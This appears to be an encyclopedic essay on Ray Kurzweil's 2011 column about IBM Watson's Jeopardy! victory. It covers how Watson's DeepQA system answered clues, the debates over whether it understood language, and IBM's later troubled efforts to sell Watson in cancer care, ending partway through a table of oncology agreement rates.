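# Ray Kurzweil's 2011 Wall Street Journal column on Watson's Jeopardy win

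## What the column said and how Watson won

On 17 February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion column by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, about a computer's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In the episode broadcast the night before, Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, had completed its victory over the show's two most successful champions. Kurzweil saw the win as a step towards machines that match human intelligence, and he forecast how soon ordinary people would have access to the same ability.

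Kurzweil had been making forecasts of this kind for two decades. He first became known for a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people, and later for books about what he calls the law of accelerating returns. This thesis holds that information technology improves exponentially, so anyone who knows the rate can estimate how much computing power will be available in a future year. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil expects this improvement to produce true artificial intelligence, human immortality and advanced nanoengineering within a few decades.

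### Kurzweil's claims

Kurzweil's argument in *When computers beat humans on Jeopardy!* (Press and Appearances, 2011) begins with the point that a computer could now play at championship level. He wrote that this made it harder for anyone to maintain that some human tasks would stay out of a computer's reach for good. As worded, the claim is modest. Sceptics who had named general-knowledge quizzes as something only people could do would now have to name something else.

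Kurzweil thought Jeopardy! was a serious test because its language, in his account, calls for a grasp of humour, puns, metaphor, analogy and irony. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's technical account, describes a plainer game in which most clues require a fact about a person, place or thing. Much of the wordplay is in the category titles (a category of ballet clues might be titled "tutu much"), and puzzles, such as clues whose answers must rhyme, make up only 2 to 3 percent of the total.

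Kurzweil then turned briefly to other fields where computers were advancing, and wrote that Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles through Californian cities and towns "without human intervention". This was wrong. Google had announced the 140,000 miles in a blog post the previous October, and Guynn (2010) reported at the time, in *Google is testing self-driving cars*, that trained engineers sat in the cars, ready to take over. That weekend the *New York Times* reported that the cars had driven 1,000 miles with no intervention and more than 140,000 with a human stepping in occasionally. CBS News repeated these figures in *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google*, and so did Carnegie Mellon (2010), a university with ties to eight of the roughly 15 people on Google's team.

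Kurzweil then asked when a personal computer would be able to do what Watson did on 90 servers. He said that price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum buys, was doubling in less than a year. At that rate, he reasoned, one server could do the work of the 90 in about seven years, and a personal computer could do it within a decade.

The arithmetic roughly holds, though the two dates imply different rates. Going from 90 machines to one takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5, doublings of computing power, and seven years allows 13 months for each. The home-computer date depends on how much weaker a home computer is than a server. Knowledge at Wharton reported that IBM executives claimed Watson had the power of 6,000 high-end home computers. By that figure, matching Watson on one home computer takes log₂ 6,000, or about 12.6, doublings, and a decade is long enough only if each takes less than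 ten months. At that pace the single server would arrive after about five years, not seven. Kurzweil also noted that with cloud computing, where people use distant machines over the internet, nobody would have to wait for home computers to catch up.

This led to his most concrete forecast, that "natural language processing" like Watson's would appear in Google, Bing and other search engines over the next five years. The term means getting computers to handle ordinary human language, written or spoken. Kurzweil described it as the ability to "understand" ordinary English (the quotation marks are his). The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Scientific American that he too expected such software to have a big effect on search within five years, though he thought systems like Watson were not yet ready. Microsoft had bought Powerset, a natural-language company, for $100 million in 2008, but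 Etzioni could see no use Microsoft had made of it.

The Turing test comes last in this chain. Kurzweil wrote that since computers had shown a basic ability to understand human language, it was only a matter of time before they passed it. The test goes back to a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Watson and the Turing Test* (Greenspun, 2011) recounts that Turing took up the question "Can machines think?" and, instead of defining "machine" and "think", replaced it with another question. In the test, a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

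The 2029 date usually attached to this forecast comes from Kurzweil's books. In the Wired interview *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he traced it to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His book from ten years earlier had given only a range, from the early 2020s to the late 2030s. He also has a $20,000 bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

### The game and the match

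In Jeopardy!, the host reads a statement, called the clue, and a contestant must respond with the question it answers. For example, the correct response to a clue about a drug that relieves the symptoms of attention deficit disorder is "What is Ritalin?" Three contestants play on a board of 30 clues, five in each of six categories, with rising dollar values. When the host stops reading, a light comes on, and the first player to press a button may respond. A player who presses before the light comes on is locked out for half a second. A right response adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players benefit from recognizing when they don't know the answer.

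Players bet on two kinds of clue. Three clues in each game are hidden "Daily Doubles". Only the player who picks one may answer it, after choosing how much to bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that is usually harder. All three players see the category and write down a bet before they get the clue and 30 seconds to respond.

IBM wanted a public challenge to follow its chess computer Deep Blue. It agreed with Jeopardy's producers to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain aloud. The game was still hard without them. Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent of the clues and got 92 percent of them right.

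Watson played Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, a month before the broadcast, as the project's leader recalled in Ferrucci (2013). The show spread the match's two games over three evenings. The first evening ended with Watson and Rutter tied at $5,000 and Jennings at $2,000. The Week's *'Jeopardy!' Are machines smarter than humans?* gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Jennings conceded with a joke on his video screen, quoted in Markoff's *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (2011): "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords".

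Watson's winning margin is weaker evidence of its skill at answering questions than it looks. Months before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that one or two games, with their hidden Daily Doubles and heavy betting, cannot measure that skill in a statistically meaningful way. Watson's speed on the buzzer also helped, and people have since argued about how much.

### How Watson arrived at an answer

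DeepQA is IBM's name for the software design behind Watson. The team had first tried to adapt IBM's existing question-answering system, then spent months adding published methods to it one by one, without success. They built DeepQA on the assumption that no single method is reliable. It runs many methods side by side, each of which produces a score, and learns from old clues how much weight to give each score. Ferrucci and colleagues count more than 100 techniques, from analysing the clue to ranking the answers, and report that no single algorithm dominated.

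Much of the work came before the game. The team loaded Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works. A program then searched the web for related documents, cut out self-contained passages, scored them for how much they added, and merged the best into Watson's collection. During play Watson had no connection to the web.

Watson first parsed the grammar of each clue and looked for a word that named the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. IBM's team found 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample, so IBM could not simply build a table of facts for each type. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

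Watson had to break some clues into smaller questions before answering them. The answer to one clue was the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States has no diplomatic relations. Watson's software could first find the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea), then substitute that list into the clue to answer the full question.

Watson then searched for possible answers by sending several differently worded queries to several search engines and databases. It extracted candidates from the results, such as an article's title or a name in a passage. This stage was meant to miss nothing, so it produced several hundred candidates. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. Watson could not answer the rest correctly, because no later step could add an answer that the search had not found. A quick round of scoring that took little computation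 then cut the list to about 100.

The heaviest computing went into finding and scoring evidence for each surviving candidate. Watson searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs assessed the passages it found. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counts shared words scores Ford and Nixon equally, because both names are in the same sentence. Another program compares the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage, and scores Nixon higher because the clue describes the person who received the pardon.

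Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, but the date ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, plain search favoured Bolivia because a border dispute had put the two countries in the news together. Geography and the better passages supported Argentina, which ended up with the higher score.

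In the last step, Watson merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined all the scores into one confidence figure for each answer. To set the weight of each score, the team ran the system on old clues with known answers, and a machine-learning program worked out which scores had gone with right answers. It used separate models for different kinds of clue. In MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011), the MIT researcher Boris Katz said this ability to weigh thousands of candidates against one another was the most important part of the design.

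Whether Watson buzzed depended on its confidence in its answer. The 2010 paper illustrates the value of judging confidence well with a hypothetical system that can answer 40 of 100 clues correctly. If the system answers every clue, it is right 40 percent of the time. If it can tell perfectly which of its answers are right and responds only to the 50 clues where it is most confident, those 50 include all 40 right answers, so it is right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything more. On an ordinary clue, a player with probability *p* of being right gains (2*p* − 1) times the clue's value on average, ignoring what rivals might do, so buzzing is worthwhile when *p* is above 50 percent. Watson's actual rule also took the state of the game into account.

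All this took two hours per clue on a single processor. But the computations were mostly independent, so the team spread them over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds.

Accuracy improved just as much. In 2006, when the work was starting, existing systems answered at most about 15 percent of Jeopardy! clues correctly, and IBM's own system got 13 percent on a sample of 500. By 2010 Watson attempted 70 percent of clues and got about 85 percent of those right. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the early systems had to answer every clue. Had Watson done the same in 2010, it would probably have scored about 70 percent. Ferrucci and colleagues report 67 percent on a different set of test questions and call that nearly level with its Jeopardy! result. Watson was winning 64 percent of practice games against former contestants, but the team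 thought it was still too weak for the very best players.

### Toronto

Watson's best-known mistake came in the Final Jeopardy round of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue, as The New Atlantis records it, described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle of the same war. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered Toronto, and the audience gasped. When the round aired in February, IBM staff had to explain the answer to an auditorium of computer and quiz enthusiasts at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to a *Wired* report that Philosophy of Science Portal (2011) reprinted.

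Watson had no good answer: its confidence in Toronto was 14 percent, against 11 percent for Chicago. Its design explains fairly well why. The clue never mentions a city. It refers to the answer only as "its", and only the category gives the type of answer. IBM's researchers had found that category titles are sometimes essential and sometimes misleading, so Watson weighed the title as one more piece of evidence. The second half of the clue also leaves out the words "airport" and "is named", which a reader supplies without noticing. Keyword search was little help because, as The New Atlantis points out, neither the clue nor the category contained words with a strong and specific link to the answer.

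Watson did have software for checking whether one place lies inside another, so when asked for an Asian city, it could favour Beijing over Sydney. But the check produced only one score among many, and the others could outweigh it. No rule required an answer under "U.S. Cities" to be in the United States. A human contestant who had never heard of O'Hare or Midway would still have guessed an American city. Katz considered Watson a great achievement, but thought blunders like this showed that it was not capable of anything like human cognition.

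Watson's confidence in its answer was appropriately low, at 14 percent. That would have kept it from answering an ordinary clue, but every player must answer in Final Jeopardy, and Watson's response appeared on the screen with five question marks after it. Watson had bet only $947. Players bet before they see the clue, so the small bet reflected luck or good strategy rather than doubt about Toronto. Watson still won the game by a wide margin.

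## Whether the win showed that a machine understood language

Watson's Toronto answer does not refute Kurzweil's argument, because he did not claim that Watson read as well as a person. He made the argument most fully in *The significance of Watson*, an essay dated 13 February 2011, four days before the newspaper column.

### From chess to language

Kurzweil recalled in the essay that he had forecast a computer chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and many people then played the result down. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, in a 2012 column about Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*, they reasoned that chess was just a game of logic and that the similes, puns and humour of human language would remain far beyond a computer. By 2011 Watson could handle some of these. When one clue described a long, tiresome speech by a frothy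 pie topping, Watson answered "meringue harangue".

*Watson* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quotes Kurzweil's essay on what sets people apart. Kurzweil argued that people combine symbols to form an idea, then use a single symbol for that idea within a larger idea, building the nested structures of language. He called Watson "a stunning example" of computers beginning to do this too.

Kurzweil finally argues that a machine that could read at a human level would surpass people. Computers already store far more than people can and recall it more reliably, so such a machine could read everything and forget none of it.

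Press and Appearances' *AI systems will prove useful long before they become self aware* (2014) quotes Kurzweil as conceding in October 2011 that Watson was "not quite at human levels" in understanding language. If it were, he said, "we would be at the Turing test level now". He attributed its win to the speed and reliability of a computer's memory. He was blunter in a 2014 interview with the *Guardian*, when he was working on AI at Google. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that Watson was "a pretty weak reader on each page" but had read 200 million pages.

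If a weak reader with a vast memory can beat the best players, a good reader with the same memory should do far better, which supports Kurzweil's forecast. But the more Watson's win depended on memory, the less evidence it provides that Watson understood language.

### Matching text

Goertzel admired Watson and shared many of Kurzweil's hopes for AI. The New Atlantis noted with some amusement that his criticism appeared on Kurzweil's own website. He thought Kurzweil's praise went too far, because Watson only matched the text of a question against a large amount of possible answer text. Human intelligence, in his account, combines language with abstract thought, habits learned without words, imagination drawn from the senses, and ideas that owe little to anything heard or read before. He said an architecture like Watson's "barely scratches the surface" of this. He was still "wholly confident"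 that within ten years Watson's successors would play the game without stupid mistakes.

Kurzweil's concession about Watson's reading partly answers this criticism, and Ken Jennings answered it more directly. Darwinian Conservatism (2015), a blog, quotes his *Slate* article comparing Watson's way of playing with his own. Human players also buzz when they feel sure enough, and Jennings came to believe that his own mind worked in "more or less the same" way. The blog suggests that he was under an illusion, and that Watson's mistakes dispel it.

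The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, published the most detailed study of those mistakes the day after the final episode. Its writer described Watson as a search engine with a little language processing added. Most clues contain specific keywords, so typing them into Google usually brings up the right response somewhere on the first page. Stephen Wolfram, the maker of the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha, had tried this with Jeopardy! clues and got surprisingly far. According to the writer, Watson did well only when keywords were enough to find the response.

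The article lists 14 examples besides Toronto. In some, Watson failed to identify what kind of answer the clue required. For a clue about the art period of some stolen paintings, Watson answered "Picasso". For a clue defining the act of listening secretly to private conversations, it ranked "eavesdropper" (79 percent confidence) above "eavesdropping" (49 percent). Under "Computer Keys", its top answer for the place "where the heart is" was the whole proverb instead of "home".

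Other clues involve inference or wordplay. One clue listed three victims of a literary character and added that "he'd be easier to catch if you'd just name him!" Anyone who knows the Harry Potter books will think of Voldemort, whose name most characters are afraid to say. Watson had 37 percent confidence in Harry Potter and 20 percent in Voldemort, and did not buzz.

The list shows real gaps, but not how common they were, because the writer picked out the failures and called the list partial. Some items are hardly failures. The host accepted one of the faulty answers, and Watson's first choice was correct in two other cases. Watson also repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, but a reader pointed out that Watson received no information about the other players' answers.

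The same reader objected that finding a page that contains the answer still leaves much of the work of identifying the answer. Watson's design supports this, since most of its computing went into choosing among the candidates its search had found. The writer replied that the methods of choosing were old ones used in a new setting, and that Watson worked mostly by statistical association, without representing the meaning of a whole sentence. That is a fair description of much of DeepQA, though it leaves out the programs that compared grammatical structure.

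### Searle and Chomsky

In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle introduced an argument meant to show that no digital computer can understand language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. He would not have changed his mind even if Watson had answered every clue correctly. He applied the argument to Watson in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Warthen quotes at length in *Just FYI*.

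Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for handling them. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Even if he gets so good at this that his answers look like a native speaker's, he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer has nothing he lacks in the room, since it has only symbols and rules for manipulating them, and "symbols are not meanings." He concludes that Watson did not understand the clues, its own answers or the fact that it had won.

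The usual reply to Searle is that the man in the room is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the boxes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if the man does not, just as a brain understands English though no single neuron does. Kurzweil agrees with this reply. He discussed the Chinese room in *How to Create a Mind*, using Watson as an example, and complained that his critics knew very little about how Watson worked. Paul Austin Murphy (2015), who writes about philosophy, enjoyed the book but found its philosophical sections "somewhat naïve". In an earlier exchange with Searle in the *New York Review of Books*, Kurzweil had objected that Searle's view excludes any non-biological system, even one whose processes are functionally equivalent to the brain's. He also held that subjective experience cannot be measured objectively.

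Kurzweil and Searle could agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a machine that passed the Turing test would not refute him, and his argument gives no reason to doubt that such a machine will be built. Kurzweil put "understand" in quotation marks in his column, and his forecasts concern what computers will be able to do. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, treated the matter as a joke. When Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, asked him whether Watson knew it had won, Ferrucci said yes, "Because I told it that it won", as Shermer relates in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*.

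The linguist Noam Chomsky made a different complaint. Make's *IBM's Watson vs Humans, Noam Chomsky, Stephen Wolfram* (2011) reprints an interview in which he says "I'm not impressed by a bigger steamroller" and "Watson understands nothing". A steamroller outdoes people by force, without showing how people do the job. Chomsky added that much work in AI impressed him, but not "these devices to sell computers". In a later interview with Singularity Weblog, he dismissed both Deep Blue and Watson as little more than publicity. Fortune (2023) reports an essay in which he and two co-authors argued that ChatGPT, too, was still far from human intelligence.

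The comparison with a steamroller suits Deep Blue better than Watson. In *Weighing Watson's Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM, Lillian Lee, a Cornell University computer scientist who works on language, said that people had dismissed Deep Blue as brute force but that this criticism did not apply to Watson. Watson had to work out how to assess and combine many kinds of evidence, and it used machine learning to estimate its own confidence. Lee called it "an absolutely extraordinary achievement". This does not answer Chomsky's complaint that such machines explain nothing about human language, but Kurzweil's forecast does not depend on their explaining it.

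Ferrucci's view lay between Kurzweil's and the critics'. He told Communications of the ACM that the breakthrough was in how his team had combined the existing fields of language processing, search, knowledge representation, machine learning and reasoning. He was more modest about understanding language, saying "we have only scratched the surface".

### The buzzer

Some critics accepted that Watson could answer questions well but doubted that the match measured this ability. Watson received each clue as text while the host read it aloud, and could often choose an answer before the host finished. The players then raced to press the button. Markoff reported that Watson, when confident of an answer, could buzz within 10 milliseconds of the signal light. A person who waits for the light typically takes about 200 milliseconds to react.

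Jennings and Rutter listened to the host to anticipate when the light would come on, and risked a lockout if they pressed early. Watson could not hear, so it could not do this. Rutter said he had beaten Watson to the buzzer a couple of times, and neither man called the arrangement necessarily unfair. But in the second round of one game, Watson buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues, or 80 percent, compared with the 62 percent Jennings averaged during his winning streak. In a short demonstration match in January, according to Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity*, the players got every clue right, so timing decided the result. Watson finished with $4,400 and Jennings with $3,400.

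In *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, the blogger dreeves (2011) thought that Watson's reactions and the humans' anticipation were both unfair advantages, and that it would be quite a coincidence if they cancelled out. He proposed treating everyone who buzzed within the first fraction of a second as tied and picking one at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) suggested adding a tenth of a second to Watson's response time. He expected that without the buzzers Watson would still have done amazingly well, but that the contest would have been much closer.

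The buzzer therefore explains part of the winning margin but not Watson's accuracy, which IBM had measured separately before the match.

A different imbalance mattered more to dreeves. People almost always understood the clue but sometimes didn't know the answer, while Watson usually had the answer stored somewhere but sometimes didn't understand the clue. For example, one clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904 and was missing a leg. Jennings guessed that Eyser had only one hand, which was wrong but was the right kind of answer. Watson said "leg", which named the right body part but not what was odd about it.

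### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, the argument moved from Watson to Kurzweil's wider forecast when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. Kurzweil expected the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses all human capabilities, around 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and there are three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, largely because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories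 become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

Copying would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with flight, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flying without knowing how the parts work together. As for building intelligence from scratch, they saw no exponential improvement in AI research. According to Ridley, Allen considered Watson's knowledge brittle and confined to its own domain.

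Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on 19 October. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was mocking. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes the reply at length. Allen had written that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared the law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one particle but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He agreed that individual technologies reach their limits. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but as they neared their limit, researchers worked harder on the next technology and the wider trend continued.

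Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. The genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of information for the brain's design, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Using the figure of 25 million bytes that Ridley reports from the book, that is one bit for every 500,000 connections. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times, and researchers who learn those patterns can use them in AI. Kurzweil cited Watson as evidence that a machine can win before it reaches human level, since its memory and speed make up for weaker reading.

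Neither Kurzweil nor Allen settled the matter. A gas is predictable because its vast number of particles average out under fixed laws, but Kurzweil had no similar theory of inventors, only a record of past trends. A short genome can also be hard to decode, and he admitted that the path from genome to brain "is not straightforward". But AI Impacts judged that Allen had also offered too little support for his claims about the speed of research, and that testing them would require comparable measures of progress.

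Cannon (2011) disputed a premise of the argument in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, claiming that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Watson lends this claim some support, because IBM's team had no theory of how people answer quiz questions and a learning program set the weights on the evidence. However, the team still had to write more than 100 separate techniques for the program to weigh.

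### Where the two sides part

One of the two main disagreements in this dispute is whether skill at the quiz carries over to other uses of language. Kurzweil thought it would. In a passage from *How to Create a Mind* reproduced on AZ Quotes, he writes that a version of Watson optimized for the Turing test "would probably come pretty close". Aaronson found great scepticism at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about whether Watson was a general question-answering system or a machine built for Jeopardy! from the start. IBM had one piece of evidence that the skill carried over, its system's similar score on a different set of questions, but those questions, unlike most conversation, also called for short factual answers. Ferrucci himself said that to go beyond one domain, a system would have to learn from its own failures and from talking with its users.

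The other disagreement is over whether one success is evidence of a trend that will reach human level by a particular date. Kurzweil saw the computer victories at chess in 1997 and Jeopardy in 2011 as results of the same growth in computing power. Aaronson thought this view might have some merit. One of his readers noted that Watson's hardware could reportedly do 80 trillion calculations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2000 managed 4.9 trillion. Aaronson wrote that if Watson really had been impossible in 2000, that was great news for AI, because it suggested that the obstacle had been a shortage of computing power rather than ignorance of how the brain works.

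But no one can work out from the growth of computing power how much further machines have to go. Commenters on Aaronson's post discussed whether 100 or 1,000 more steps as large as the one from chess to Jeopardy! lay between Jeopardy! and the Turing test. Aaronson said that Watson had cut his estimate of the time to the singularity from 5,000 years to 4,000, and admitted to making up both numbers. Kurzweil wrote in his 2012 book that he was not prepared to move his own date of 2029 any earlier. Three years before the match, dreeves had bet, on terms borrowed from the Kapor bet, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2018. He stood to win $100 or lose $10,000, which makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of a pass below about 1 percent. After watching Watson's victory, he was as sure as ever that he would win the bet.

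## What happened when IBM tried to sell Watson

IBM acted as though Watson's skill would carry over to other work. The day after the final episode, it advertised that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson?*, reports that David Ferrucci, whose team had engineered Watson, was meanwhile warning colleagues to be careful what they promised. He told them it was built to identify word patterns and predict correct answers for one game, and he thought it might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. "It wasn't the marketing message," he recalled. He left IBM the following year.

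### From quiz machine to business

Customers asked for a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell them. The winning machine filled a room and drew 85,000 watts, and IBM had built it to play Jeopardy. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr he had recommended starting with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. IBM's managers wanted Watson to recommend cancer treatments instead.

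In January 2014 IBM set up a Watson business unit and said it would invest more than $1 billion in it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within a decade. She called health care the company's "moon shot". IBM created a second unit, Watson Health, in 2015 and spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and diagnostic images. One of them, Truven, cost $2.6 billion and came with the records of 100 million patients.

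IBM did not publish separate results for Watson, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came to Rometty's goal, but Watson Health fell well short of it. According to the trade magazine MM+M, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson by 2018. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Watson Health took in nearly $1 billion but made no profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the unit's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg put it at more than $1 billion, about a quarter of what IBM had spent on acquisitions. IBM kept the Watson name and in 2023 launched watsonx, a set of products for building and running AI models, including large language models.

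### The MD Anderson project

The first big medical project was at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which signed a contract with IBM in June 2012 to build the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was meant to take in patients' records, medical literature and research data, and to advise cancer doctors elsewhere so that their patients got the same standard of care as patients at MD Anderson. MD Anderson (2013) also expected it to help researchers compare patients who had responded differently to the same therapy and form hypotheses about why.

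According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, the project began with one type of leukemia. The hospital added five more types after eight months, and lung cancer two years after that. It extended IBM's contract 12 times.

Some doctors were impressed. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes a June 2015 *Washington Post* article in which Koichi Takahashi, a leukemia specialist at MD Anderson, praised Watson's ability to put together a patient's history, saying, "He beats me." Fifteen months later, IBM ended its support for the system.

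The University of Texas System published an audit of the project on 31 January 2017. The hospital had spent about $62 million, including almost $40 million paid to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, almost all of it without the board's approval. No doctor was using the system to treat patients, and no other hospital had tried it. The hospital's agreement with IBM at the time described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited its use in treatment. The hospital had also replaced its electronic records system in 2016, and nobody had updated the Advisor to work with the new one.

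The auditors examined contracts, purchasing and compliance. They wrote that their report was not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. The audit therefore did not conclude that the technology didn't work, though people often cite the $62 million as if it had. IBM made the same point in its defence, and added that the system had been 90 percent accurate in supporting decisions about lung cancer. A later review of cancer software, *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records*, gives it a recall of 0.999 and a precision of 0.88 on lung cancer therapies, which means it missed almost none of the appropriate options, and about one in eight of those it proposed was not appropriate. These results are good, but they don't show how the system would have performed at the outside hospitals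 it was meant to serve.

The people involved disagree about why the project ended. Lynda Chin, the cancer researcher who led it until 2015, called it a technical success in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. The auditors had faulted Chin for signing a contract change without authority and for paying for work that IBM and PwC had not delivered. She admitted the first was a mistake but denied the second, saying that the work had changed since the contracts were written, as it does in research. Chin's husband, Ronald DePinho, who was then the hospital's president, wrote that he had put the project on hold to develop a better plan for selling the system.

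Chin told the *Wall Street Journal* that other hospitals had shown little interest in the system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. To use it, they would have had to upload confidential patient records to MD Anderson's copy of Watson on IBM's cloud, and Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, thinks they refused. That is a guess, but it would explain why a system that performed well in tests was never used outside MD Anderson.

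### Watson for Oncology

IBM did get a different cancer product, Watson for Oncology, into hospitals. Developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, it took a patient's details and labelled possible treatments as recommended (green), for consideration (orange) or not recommended (red). Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson's products.

IBM's marketing gave the impression that Watson worked out its advice from a mass of medical literature. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation, reprinted in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which reported that a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors told the system which treatment to recommend for each kind of patient. The doctors reinforced this training with real cases from their hospital, but the system learned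 from those cases which treatments the doctors preferred, not how long the patients lived. Watson searched the literature only to attach supporting articles to a recommendation that the doctors' training had already determined.

Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, saw Watson recommend a drug for some patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, though he normally used it only when the cancer had. As evidence, Watson attached a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. It could not explain why it had chosen the drug.

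STAT's second major report, in July 2018, drew on internal IBM documents. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* describes them as slides that Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented the previous summer. It reports that the slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's own medical specialists and customers had found. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* adds that IBM's engineers and Sloan Kettering were blamed in the documents for training the system on a few hypothetical patients and a few specialists' preferences.

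IBM, however, publicly maintained that the recommendations drew on data from real patients, and said that 230 hospitals were using the system, which covered 13 cancers (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018). Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, notes that no patients were harmed. The phrase "multiple examples" also doesn't show how often the advice was bad.

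Most published research on the product measured how often its advice agreed with that of a hospital's own doctors. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. They found agreement in 81.5 percent of cases when they counted treatments in either the green or the orange group, and 52.7 percent when they counted only the green group. In the seven studies with full data, the doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against in nearly 10 percent of cases.

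The average hides enormous variation. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. These are some of the results they collected:

| Cancer | Country | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | India | 638 | 93% |
| Breast | China | 1,977 | 56% |
| Breast | South Korea | 95 | 23.2% |
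| Lung | South Korea | 405 | 92.4% |
| Lung | China | 149 | 65.8% |
| Stomach | South Korea | 322 | 87.0% |
| Stomach | China | 235 | 54.5% |
| Stomach | China | 42 | 11.9% |
| Colon and rectum | China | 250 | 91% |
| Colon and rectum | South Korea | 656 | 65.8% |
| Ovary | China | 24 | 95.8% |

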